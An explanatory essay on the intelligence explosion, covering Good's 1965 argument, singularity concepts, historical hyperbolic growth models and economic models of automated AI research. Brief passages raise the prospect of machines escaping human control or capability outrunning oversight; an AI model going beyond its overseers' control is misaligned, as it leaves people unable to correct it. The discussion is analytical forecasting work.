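# Will There Be an Intelligence Explosion, and Can Humanity Cope with the Growth of Information Without One?

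## What are an intelligence explosion and an information explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a possible event in which artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up its own development so much that years of progress take months or less. An information explosion is the growth of recorded knowledge and messages faster than anyone can take them in. The British mathematician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion and made the classic argument for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The phrase "information explosion" dates back to at least 1955, when Pat Weaver, president of the American broadcaster NBC, used it in a speech about television.

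An intelligence explosion would greatly increase the ability to think, whereas an information explosion greatly increases the amount of information there is to think about. Information can grow without anyone becoming more intelligent, as when a library doubles its collection.

Scientists of Good's day were already struggling to keep up with the growth of knowledge. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend and colleague, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported von Neumann's regret that no one could any longer know more than a third of pure mathematics in more than a passing way. In January 1963 the White House published the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Science, Government, and Information*, and President Kennedy's opening statement named better communication of research results as a major opportunity for American science. The number of things worth knowing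 can grow without limit, but Good, who gave one of the talks behind his paper that same month, wrote that a person cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime. That is about 390 a day for seventy years.

The two explosions are also related, because more intelligent machines might help people sift through a literature that has grown too large for them to read, but would add to it too. So it makes sense to ask both whether machines that improve machines will cause a runaway rise in capability and whether people can manage the growth of knowledge if no such machines arrive.

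### Good's argument

Good makes the following argument in only a few sentences of a long paper, most of which is about memory and meaning in the brain.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
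4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on, until human intelligence is far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his definition guarantees only one round of improvement. People built the machine, and the machine designs better than people, so it can build something better than itself if a better design exists. Later rounds require that each gain in design skill still produces a worthwhile gain in the next machine. For the process to be an "explosion", the rounds must also not take too long. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the repetition is only implicit in Good's text. Ord calls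 the time that one round takes the generation time, and Good gave no figure for it.

The argument also doesn't cover how anyone would build the first machine. Good expected it to be a very large artificial neural network that would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, which was a good guess. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and nobody did. B. V. Bowden told British television viewers in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good answered that a merely human-level machine would indeed be uneconomic, but that for double the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent. The missed date suggests that he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but it doesn't weaken the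 case for the loop, which starts only once such a machine exists.

Unlike the other conditions, docility is not needed for the explosion to happen, only for people to be assured of benefiting from it. Good gave it half a sentence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) complained that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. His complaint is slightly unfair, because Good did allow that the human race might become redundant. Good also suggested valuing the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, but said it was uncertain whether that value would be positive or negative. He nonetheless opened his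 own paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early.

### The loop in software and in hardware

Researchers now call Good's loop recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term very broadly. It applies whether people still do almost all the work or none of it, and whether an AI system edits its own files or builds a new system from scratch. It also covers gains that explode, raise the pace of progress by some fixed multiple, or fizzle out. In this sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun, since AI systems help write the code for their successors, but an intelligence explosion has not.

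*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration in AI progress caused by AI itself, in contrast to the fast but largely steady progress of recent years. The paper distinguishes between hardware and software advances as sources of this acceleration. Hardware advances raise the quality and quantity of the computers that train and run AI systems. Software advances improve everything else: algorithms, data, code and the way a laboratory organises its research. A software-driven intelligence explosion would come from software advances alone, with the stock of computing hardware roughly fixed.

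*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two feedback loops in hardware. In the first, AI can design better chips, which then run better AI. In the second, AI and robots can build more chips by automating everything from mining the raw materials to running the factories. Both loops have longer delays than software improvements do. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and improvements made after training take much less. A new chip technology takes many months to reach the factories and then a useful number of chips, and a new chip factory takes years.

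These delays explain why most of the recent debate concerns software. A better algorithm can be used in AI research almost at once. But Davidson and colleagues argue that even if the software feedback loop is too weak to cause an explosion by itself, one could still follow from software and chip design together, or from those two plus chip production, and that it would probably arrive less suddenly.

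Davidson and colleagues don't set a threshold for how fast progress must be to count as an intelligence explosion, because they think any threshold would be fairly arbitrary. "Years into months" is a convention, but a useful one, because laws, elections and safety research would struggle to keep up with progress at that speed.

### What "singularity" means

People often use "singularity" as another name for the intelligence explosion, and the habit causes trouble, because the word has several meanings.

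In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity goes to infinity in finite time. For example, 1/(10 − t) equals 1 when t is 9, 10 when t is 9.9 and 1,000 when t is 9.999, and it has no finite value when t reaches 10. A quantity that doubles steadily, by contrast, is finite on every date, however large it gets. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. If a model predicts a singularity on some date, the model must fail and something else must take over before then.

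Futurists borrowed the word and use it for at least three ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, classified its uses in a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, and his classification still works with some adjustment.

Steady acceleration is the mildest version. Technology helps create more technology, so change speeds up, typically along smooth exponential curves, with no sudden break required. In the strong form, which Yudkowsky links with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the curves are regular enough to predict when future inventions will arrive.

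A horizon of prediction is a different idea, and the oldest. In his obituary of von Neumann, Ulam recalled a conversation they had about how the accelerating progress of technology and changes in human life seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing, and he does not mention intelligent machines in the passage. Just before it, he describes von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in abstract science.

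Vinge popularized the use of "singularity" to mean the emergence of superhuman intelligence. He noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas he considered superhumanity essential to the idea. He argued by analogy. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection works, but people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and animals, and they would create further minds on a shorter time scale, as in Good's loop. Vinge added that this would lead to a point where existing models of the world stop being useful.

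Yudkowsky places Vinge in the event horizon school and credits him with coining the word "singularity". However, Ulam's obituary of von Neumann used the word in 1958, 25 years before Vinge first used the idea in print. Vinge's own list of his essays, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, places that first use in *Omni* magazine in January 1983.

Yudkowsky's main point, that the three ideas support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms, holds up better. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict the state of the world in 2099. If the horizon is real, no human can make that forecast. If the intelligence explosion is real, the old curve is too slow, because human engineers set its pace. Fifty years of smooth progress in chips is therefore good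 evidence for acceleration but weak evidence for an intelligence explosion.

A separate problem with the strong horizon claim is that people can be fairly confident about some outcomes even when they can't predict a superior mind's moves. The claim's usual defence is that to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, one would have to play as well as Deep Blue. That is true, but a much weaker player could still have bet safely on who would win.

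### Vinge's routes, and the glut

Vinge gave his paper in March 1993 at a symposium on visions of the coming century, and NASA, one of whose research centres sponsored the event, printed it in the proceedings. He listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
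- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

All but the last depend largely on better computer hardware. He based his date on the steady trend in hardware, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Only the first item is an AI project in the ordinary sense. Vinge called the network and interface routes intelligence amplification, and he thought they were very likely much easier than pure AI, since engineers would be building on a mind that already works. His more modest suggestions included chess tournaments open to teams of people and computers, decision software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving it, and local networks that make a group more effective than its members. He had hoped that amplification would also be safer, but he became unsure.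 One of his reviewers warned that it could create a "rather sinister elite", and amplified humans would keep an evolved taste for deadly competition that a machine built from nothing might lack.

He defines amplification very broadly, counting every improvement in people's ability to find information and pass it on as some increase over natural intelligence. By that standard, a good search tool and a superhuman mind both amplify intelligence, though the tool does so far less. A good search tool is also what someone with too much information needs. This everyday kind of amplification, in which tools and methods raise what people and groups can do without replacing them, is usually called augmentation.

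Vinge linked the two explosions in a parenthetical remark. Explaining why superhumanity mattered so much to him, he wrote that without it "we would get a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He cited *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), in which the biologist Gunther Stent predicted an end of progress. Later in the paper, Vinge described how such a world might look. People would probably regard it as a golden age, but designers would fail to automate the growing complexity of their own work, hardware would stop improving, and the very powerful machines that people had would never wake up.

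In this remark, Vinge assumed that technology can produce riches faster than unaided people can use them. He offered no evidence for this beyond the reference to Stent, and his own account of amplification counts against it. If ordinary tools already help people absorb knowledge, readers could improve a good deal without becoming superhuman, and a glut need not be permanent. Whether the tools improve faster than knowledge accumulates is an empirical question.

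### Four possible outcomes

Crossing the two questions gives four cases.

| | People cope | People do not cope |
|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence explosion** | Very fast progress that people still steer | Capability outruns oversight and adaptation |
| **No intelligence explosion** | Knowledge grows, and tools and institutions keep it usable | Vinge's glut: discoveries pile up unused |

Hopes for a well-managed explosion rest partly on AI itself. Chan and colleagues expect that AI could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and they allow that it could also speed up safety research and adaptation. But they fear that the acceleration would be uneven. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues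 that a century of technological progress in a few years would bring a rapid succession of choices that are hard to reverse, including choices about new weapons and the moral standing of digital beings.

The cases without an explosion get less attention, although Vinge himself gave a talk in 2007 called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?". AI could still improve in these cases. For example, recursive self-improvement might double the pace of research and then level off, which would not be an explosion but would still leave people with far more to read.

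"Coping" also means different things in the two halves of the table. Without an intelligence explosion, it is mostly a matter of absorption, which means finding, checking and using what somebody already knows. If there is an intelligence explosion, coping mostly means control, and above all making sound decisions in time. A society could be good at absorption and bad at control, or the reverse.

The question is urgent in late 2026. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, say that the full automation of AI research within a few years should be taken seriously. Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up, so they would come too late if governments waited for the explosion to start.

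## Does the past growth of population and knowledge point to a singularity?

For most of history, the more people there were, the faster their number grew. Some writers see this pattern, and similar ones in economic output and invention, as a sign that humanity was heading for a singularity long before anyone built a computer. Their argument depends on the shape of the growth curve and on whether the cause of that shape still operates, so it needs no assumptions about AI.

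### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

One equation covers both kinds of growth:

dN/dt = aN^(1+k)

Here N is the size of the population, dN/dt is the number of people it gains per year, and a and k are constants. Dividing both sides by N gives the growth rate, aN^k. If k is 0, the growth rate is always a, and the population grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. If k is above 0, a larger population grows at a faster rate. This is hyperbolic growth, and its doubling time keeps shrinking.

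The case where k is 1 is easiest to solve. The quantity 1/N then falls by the same amount, a, every year, so it reaches zero on a definite date, t₀. As 1/N approaches zero, N goes to infinity. The solution is N = 1/(a(t₀ − t)), and each doubling takes half of the time that remains before t₀. Other positive values of k also give a mathematical singularity at a finite date.

Suppose that two populations each start at 1 million and take 500 years to double for the first time.

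| Population (millions) | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 500 years | 500 years |
| 2 to 4 | 500 years | 250 years |
| 4 to 8 | 500 years | 125 years |
| 8 to 16 | 500 years | 62.5 years |
| 16 to 32 | 500 years | 31.25 years |

The hyperbolic population would go through infinitely many doublings in 1,000 years.

World population used to look much more like the right-hand column. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer assembled estimates going back a million years. If we interpolate between his figures, the population took about 1,150 years to double from 170 million in the year 1. The next four doublings took roughly 580, 145, 75 and 37 years.

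### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) first made this pattern famous in *Doomsday*. They worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, and they began by disagreeing with biologists, who usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth because its members compete for food and space. Under that assumption, growth follows an S-curve, which starts out almost exponential and levels off at a ceiling, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle.

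The engineers argued that this need not apply to creatures that can communicate. People can form coalitions, and in the limit the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. More people could then make each person safer and better fed, so that births exceed deaths by a wider margin. They therefore let the growth rate rise with N, which corresponds to k > 0 in the equation above.

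To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the constants by least squares. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a k of about 1.01, so the best fit was almost exactly the simple case. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7%. The fitted date also seemed stable. By the engineers' calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the evidence available in his day, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

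Von Foerster and his colleagues put doomsday on Friday, 13 November 2026. They chose the exact day as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, although their estimate of 2026.87 does fall on about that date. The estimate had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

For 1960, with 66.87 years to go, the formula divides 179 billion by 66.87 to the power 0.99, which is 64.1, and gives a population of 2.79 billion. For 2020, with 6.87 years to go, it gives 26.6 billion. The actual populations up to 1990 in the table below come from Kremer.

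| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | about 7.8 |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.06 |

For the start of 2026, less than a year before doomsday, the formula gives about 205 billion people, roughly 25 times the actual number.

The table also helps to date the formula's failure. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) puts the start of the divergence within a few years of the 1960 paper, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says that it became evident from the late 1970s. The later date fits better. In the 1960s the population grew by 2.0% a year, faster than the 1.6% that the formula implied. By the 1980s it was growing by 1.8%, against an implied 2.4%. Because of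 the faster growth in the 1960s, the actual population stayed above the formula's figure until the 1990s, so for thirty years anyone looking only at the totals would have thought that growth was keeping up with the formula.

### More people, more ideas

The 1960 paper described the pattern but didn't really explain it, because "coalitions" is a vague mechanism. Kremer proposed a better mechanism based on two assumptions.

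The first assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Everyone can benefit from every invention, because using an idea does not use it up. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many useful ideas, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. The second assumption, from Thomas Malthus, is that technology determines how many people the land can feed and that people have children until they reach that limit, so better farming leads to more farmers rather than richer ones. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size, which is hyperbolic growth with k equal to 1.

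The data fit this well. Across 37 periods since 1,000,000 BC, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people, and population size explained 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when longer periods are given more weight. But the early numbers are educated guesses from archaeology, and many other things have increased over history.

Kremer therefore added a test that doesn't depend on a trend over time. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut several populations off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the regions with more land, and so more people, should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmanians lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had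 died out. Kremer ranked the four inhabited regions by technology and got the same order as for land area, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

This is good evidence for the direction of the effect but weaker evidence for its size. When Kremer fitted his simplest model to the Old World, it gave the Americas a population density of 0.056, less than a sixth of the estimated density. A large continent also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so land area reflects more than just the number of inventors.

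### What broke the pattern

In the old loop, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output. The loop broke when more output stopped leading to more people.

Kremer explains why. Families can have children only so fast, so once technology improves faster than the population can grow, income per person rises. For poor families, higher income means more surviving children, but at higher incomes people have fewer because their time is worth more, especially as women's wages rise, and because they spend more on educating each child. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

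Von Foerster and his colleagues saw that families would have to shrink to a little over two children, but they thought this would take a deliberate control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat". They mentioned heavy taxes on large families as one proposal. In most countries, prosperity reduced family size instead.

After the break, growth in living standards became steady. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, even though the growth of world output has accelerated greatly over the past 10,000 years. He argues that these facts are compatible because growth accelerated while people, capital and technology could all increase one another, and stopped accelerating when richer people no longer had more children. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic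 growth* adds that if new ideas get harder to find, even steady growth requires an ever larger population to look for them. The steady growth of the industrial era is therefore not evidence against Kremer's loop, since it is roughly what one should expect once higher incomes no longer lead to more children.

### From people to output

Total economic output may be a better guide than population to a society's capacity to innovate, because a society of fewer, richer people can spend more on research. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, studies gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and ends at $73.6 trillion.

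Roodman's model lets growth speed up as the economy gets larger, and adds random shocks to account for events such as plagues and wars. The model made an infinite economy almost certain, though he had hoped the randomness would make it only a possibility. In simulations starting from 2019, the median year in which the economy became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

That range covers only random shocks and uncertainty about the model's constants. It leaves out the possibility that the model has the wrong form, and Roodman found signs that it does. He fitted the model to the data up to each date and checked where the next figure fell among its forecasts. In 1820, 1870 and 1913, output was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, so the Industrial Revolution was more than random variation around the earlier trend. The four figures since 1990 were all low compared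 with the forecasts. The straight line he drew through the data on suitably stretched axes reaches $500 trillion in 2037. To get there from 2019, the world economy would have to grow by about 11% a year, three times its average rate between 2000 and 2019.

Roodman doesn't believe in the infinity either. The time new techniques take to spread is enough to rule it out. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up, the simulated boom turned into a collapse. He concludes that the long-run tendency is towards instability, which could mean a surge or a crash. This claim is much weaker than a predicted date for a singularity, and the data support it better.

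### How much a fitted curve can tell

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) refitted world population with data up to 2023 and found that growth followed different curves in different periods. It was roughly exponential until about 3000 BCE, then somewhat faster than exponential, and hyperbolic only between about 1700 and 2000. He attributes the shift to hyperbolic growth to fossil fuels. Extrapolating the hyperbolic curve gives a singularity in 2030, close to the date predicted in 1960.

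But the population has been falling below that curve since 2000. Yakovenko therefore replaced the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 and a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. His own data are already evidence against a 2030 peak. The population was 8.06 billion in 2023, and with about 70 million more people each year, it would have passed his maximum by around the end of 2025. His curve also has to be symmetrical about 2030, though nothing about birth rates requires that.

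Yakovenko also describes an earlier study in which Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted population figures up to 2000 with singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050. All three dates gave decent fits, with only slightly different exponents. Data from well before a singularity constrain its date poorly, because a small change in the exponent can offset a change of decades in the date.

A good fit can therefore show that growth was faster than exponential over a long period, and a bad fit can reveal a break, as Roodman's checks did. But a good fit can't show that the cause of the growth will continue. The doomsday equation fitted nineteen centuries of data but failed within a few decades because parents changed their behaviour, which the equation had no term for. It also fails for the distant past, placing the first human being about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe.

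### Kurzweil's law and the problem of hindsight

Knowledge is harder to count than people. Researchers can count scientific papers, but these cover only the past few centuries, and a paper is not always an advance. Ray Kurzweil tried to measure progress itself. In *Kurzweil's Law* (2004), he argues that evolution uses the best methods from one stage to build the next. Evolution produced people, people produced technology, and technology now helps produce better technology, so the rate of progress increases exponentially. He calls this the law of accelerating returns.

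*Reinventing humanity* claims that the rate of innovation doubles every decade. It calculates that the twentieth century achieved about 20 years' worth of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and that the twenty-first will achieve about 20,000 years' worth. Counting back from 2000, the decades are worth 10 years, 5 years, 2.5 years and so on, which adds up to about 20. Counting forward, they are worth 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 10,240 years, which adds up to 20,460.

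A rate that doubles every decade is exponential, so even Kurzweil's figures don't imply a mathematical singularity. He must mean a break in human affairs, and we can't work out from the formula how much progress would cause one. The larger difficulty is that nobody has a way to measure a "year of progress", so the evidence comes from lists of milestones, such as the first stone tools, writing and the transistor. The gaps between milestones get shorter towards the present.

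The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, is an unusually well-placed critic because he compiled the list that Kurzweil used for a central graph early in *The Singularity Is Near*. He grouped 302 milestones from various sources into 28 clusters, from the Big Bang to the internet. He admits that the data are weak. One source had no dates, so he supplied them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was a biology professor's class assignment. He also assumed that all milestones are equally important and that a milestone's importance equals the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. Under these assumptions, a shorter gap automatically means more change, so the graph shows accelerating change only because the gaps between milestones shrink.

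Modis's best objection is that people remember recent events better than distant ones. When someone told him that he should have included Facebook, he wondered whether anyone would have heard of it in a thousand years. If events fade from memory with time, any list of them will crowd towards the date it was compiled, even if progress is steady. This could be tested by checking whether lists drawn up in 1900 crowd towards 1900 just as modern ones crowd towards 2000. If they do, much of the acceleration is an illusion. Modis didn't run that test, so he has shown only that hindsight could produce the pattern.

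Some of the acceleration must be real, since growth in world population and output also sped up, and those measures don't depend on anyone's choice of milestones. But the list of milestones can't support forecasts. Modis fitted an exponential curve to it, which predicted the next milestone in 2009 and infinite change in the early 2020s. An S-curve fitted about as well and predicted the next milestone in 2033.

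Modis prefers the S-curve because all natural growth eventually levels off. This is probably true, but it is useful only if one knows where the ceiling is, and early data are as poor a guide to the ceiling of an S-curve as to the end date of a hyperbola. He estimated that when an S-curve visibly departs from an exponential, it has about a sevenfold increase left. A trend that has not yet bent could have far more. Modis himself thought that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but more than nine Americans in ten now use it. When he fitted an S-curve to world population since 1900, it levelled off during this century, but a fit to the past 2,000 years gave a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people.

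### Could AI repair the loop?

The old acceleration stopped because extra output no longer produced extra inventors. Industrial machinery couldn't replace them, because machines such as tractors help people do more physical work but don't generate new ideas. Rich countries partly made up for the missing inventors by sending a larger share of their people into research, but that share can't rise forever.

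AI that could do research would be a more complete repair. Money would buy computers, the computers would run more AI researchers, their discoveries would raise output, and the extra output would buy more computers. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that growth can again become faster than exponential if more output leads to more people. The equations don't require those "people" to be human. Roodman likewise thinks AI is the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

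History partly supports this argument. Kremer showed that population growth can accelerate even if ideas become harder to find. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage, the growth rate of population still rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population size. The rate rises more slowly than in his simplest model, but growth is still hyperbolic.

However, the historical record is of human inventors, who could do every part of the job. AI fully restores the loop only if it can do the same. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could never go more than ten times faster, however many AI systems did the rest. Output must also keep funding more AI researchers, which depends on chips and electricity. And the difficulty of finding new ideas may rise faster in AI than it did in farming.

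Even if AI does restart the acceleration, the old dates of 2026, 2030 and 2047 can't be used to predict when a singularity would occur, because they all come from economies in which a new inventor took about twenty years to raise. A computer can start another copy of an AI system almost at once, so a new loop could run much faster than the old one. It could also fade after a few rounds. An intelligence explosion could begin inside a few AI companies well before it appeared in world output. Its course would depend on how much each advance in AI adds to the research effort and how much harder the next advance is to find.

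## When would self-improving AI speed up, and when would it fade?

A better designer doesn't necessarily make a proportionally better successor. If each generation improves on the last by less and less, Good's loop can continue forever without producing much total improvement.

### The proportionality premise

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote Good's argument to make clear what a sceptic has to deny. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument goes:

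1. There will be AI before long (within centuries).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (within decades).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++.

Each step assumes that no disaster, resource shortage or decision to stop gets in the way. Chalmers defends step 2 by pointing out that engineers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm once it works. Copying a human brain into a computer would be an exception, because a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one.

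Step 3, Good's loop, depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every system could design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the first designer. Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail is a series of gains that halve each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Infinitely many generations would then add only about 21% in total. The thesis could also fail because intelligence has a ceiling, or because more intelligent systems are not always better designers. But it only has to hold for enough generations to reach AI++.

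The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking improvements can approach a limit. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers answered that his argument defines each new system as better than its predecessor by at least a fixed amount, so the improvements can't keep shrinking toward zero. This answers the formal objection, but nobody knows whether each system could design one that much better than itself. Chalmers agreed that the proportionality thesis was the key issue, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

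He also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. In it, a superteacher is someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This reasoning has the same form as Good's. But a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the human brain limits what any teaching can achieve. The parody doesn't refute Good, because AI designers can change the system that learns as well as how it is taught. But it does show that the form of his argument isn't enough without evidence of how much each improvement helps produce the next.

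In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated self-improvement as an investment and asked how much extra thinking an AI system gets back when it spends its thinking on improving itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The crucial number was k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gave rise to. A chain reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. He described three possibilities for AI.

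In the "intelligence fizzle", k is well below 1 because each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing. If an effort of w improves a system by only log(w), reinvesting the improvement achieves almost nothing. For example, if w is 1,000, the first improvement is 6.908, the second attempt raises it to 6.915, and further attempts leave it at 6.915 to three decimal places.

In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, k is slightly above 1. AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and growth speeds up gradually. In the "intelligence explosion" scenario, k is far above 1 because AI can use its gains to improve its own mind, which human inventors could never do. Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence that minds are not exponentially hard to improve, since getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from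 *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. The timing suggests that natural selection didn't run into steeply diminishing returns over that period, but engineers use different methods and may already have found the easy improvements. He called for formal models of these returns, which researchers could check against history.

### The standard growth model

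Most later work starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised in 1995 to describe how research improves the technology of a whole economy. Chan and colleagues use this version for AI software:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality and E is the amount of research labour. Software quality is 2 if AI systems need half as much computing as they did at the start to achieve the same result. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if λ is 0.5 they make it only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

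growth rate = E^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as the software improves. If β is about 1, each doubling of software quality takes twice as long as the one before.

Full automation changes this because better software also means more researchers. If a new algorithm lets each AI researcher run on half the computing power, the same computers can run twice as many of them. Research labour is then proportional to software quality, so E = kA, where k is now just a constant and not the neutron number. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

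growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is k^λ. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises. If they are equal, it stays constant, and if λ is smaller, it falls. The returns to research effort, r = λ/β, combine the two exponents into one number, and the threshold is r = 1.

The ratio r is also the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research labour, because steady growth in quality requires E^λ to rise in step with A^β. If r is 2, doubling the researchers eventually makes the software four times as good. Under full automation, that improvement provides four times as many researchers, which is more than enough to sustain the next round. If r is 0.5, doubling the researchers improves the software by only 41%, which adds too little labour for the next round to keep up the pace.

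Better software translates exactly into more researchers only when A measures the efficiency of running AI systems. Some advances instead make training more efficient, letting a company train a more capable system on the same computers. For these advances, Chan and colleagues must assume that the extra capability is worth a proportional number of extra researchers, which they admit is questionable.

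### Nine doublings at three values of r

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, so r is 1.39. The exponents differ by 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how fast software improvements alone are reducing the computing needed for training. Progress becomes ten times as fast after 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine, and nine doublings take about 17 months. At that speed, what is now a year of progress would take about five weeks.

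The table compares their example with two other cases. In one, r is exactly 1. In the other, λ is 0.80 and β is still 1.01, so r is 0.79. All durations are in months.

| Doubling of software quality | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Third | 2.6 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| All nine together | 17 | 40.5 | 78 |

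In the first case, the durations shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 19 months, which is a mathematical singularity. But Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually drop below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits.

When r is 0.79, progress fades but doesn't stop. Software still becomes 512 times as good in six and a half years, although by then it is improving at only about a quarter of its original rate. Under the same equation, those nine doublings would take about 200 years with a fixed human workforce and no help from AI, so even a loop that fades can be very valuable. Companies have so far avoided such slow progress by hiring ever more researchers and buying ever more computers.

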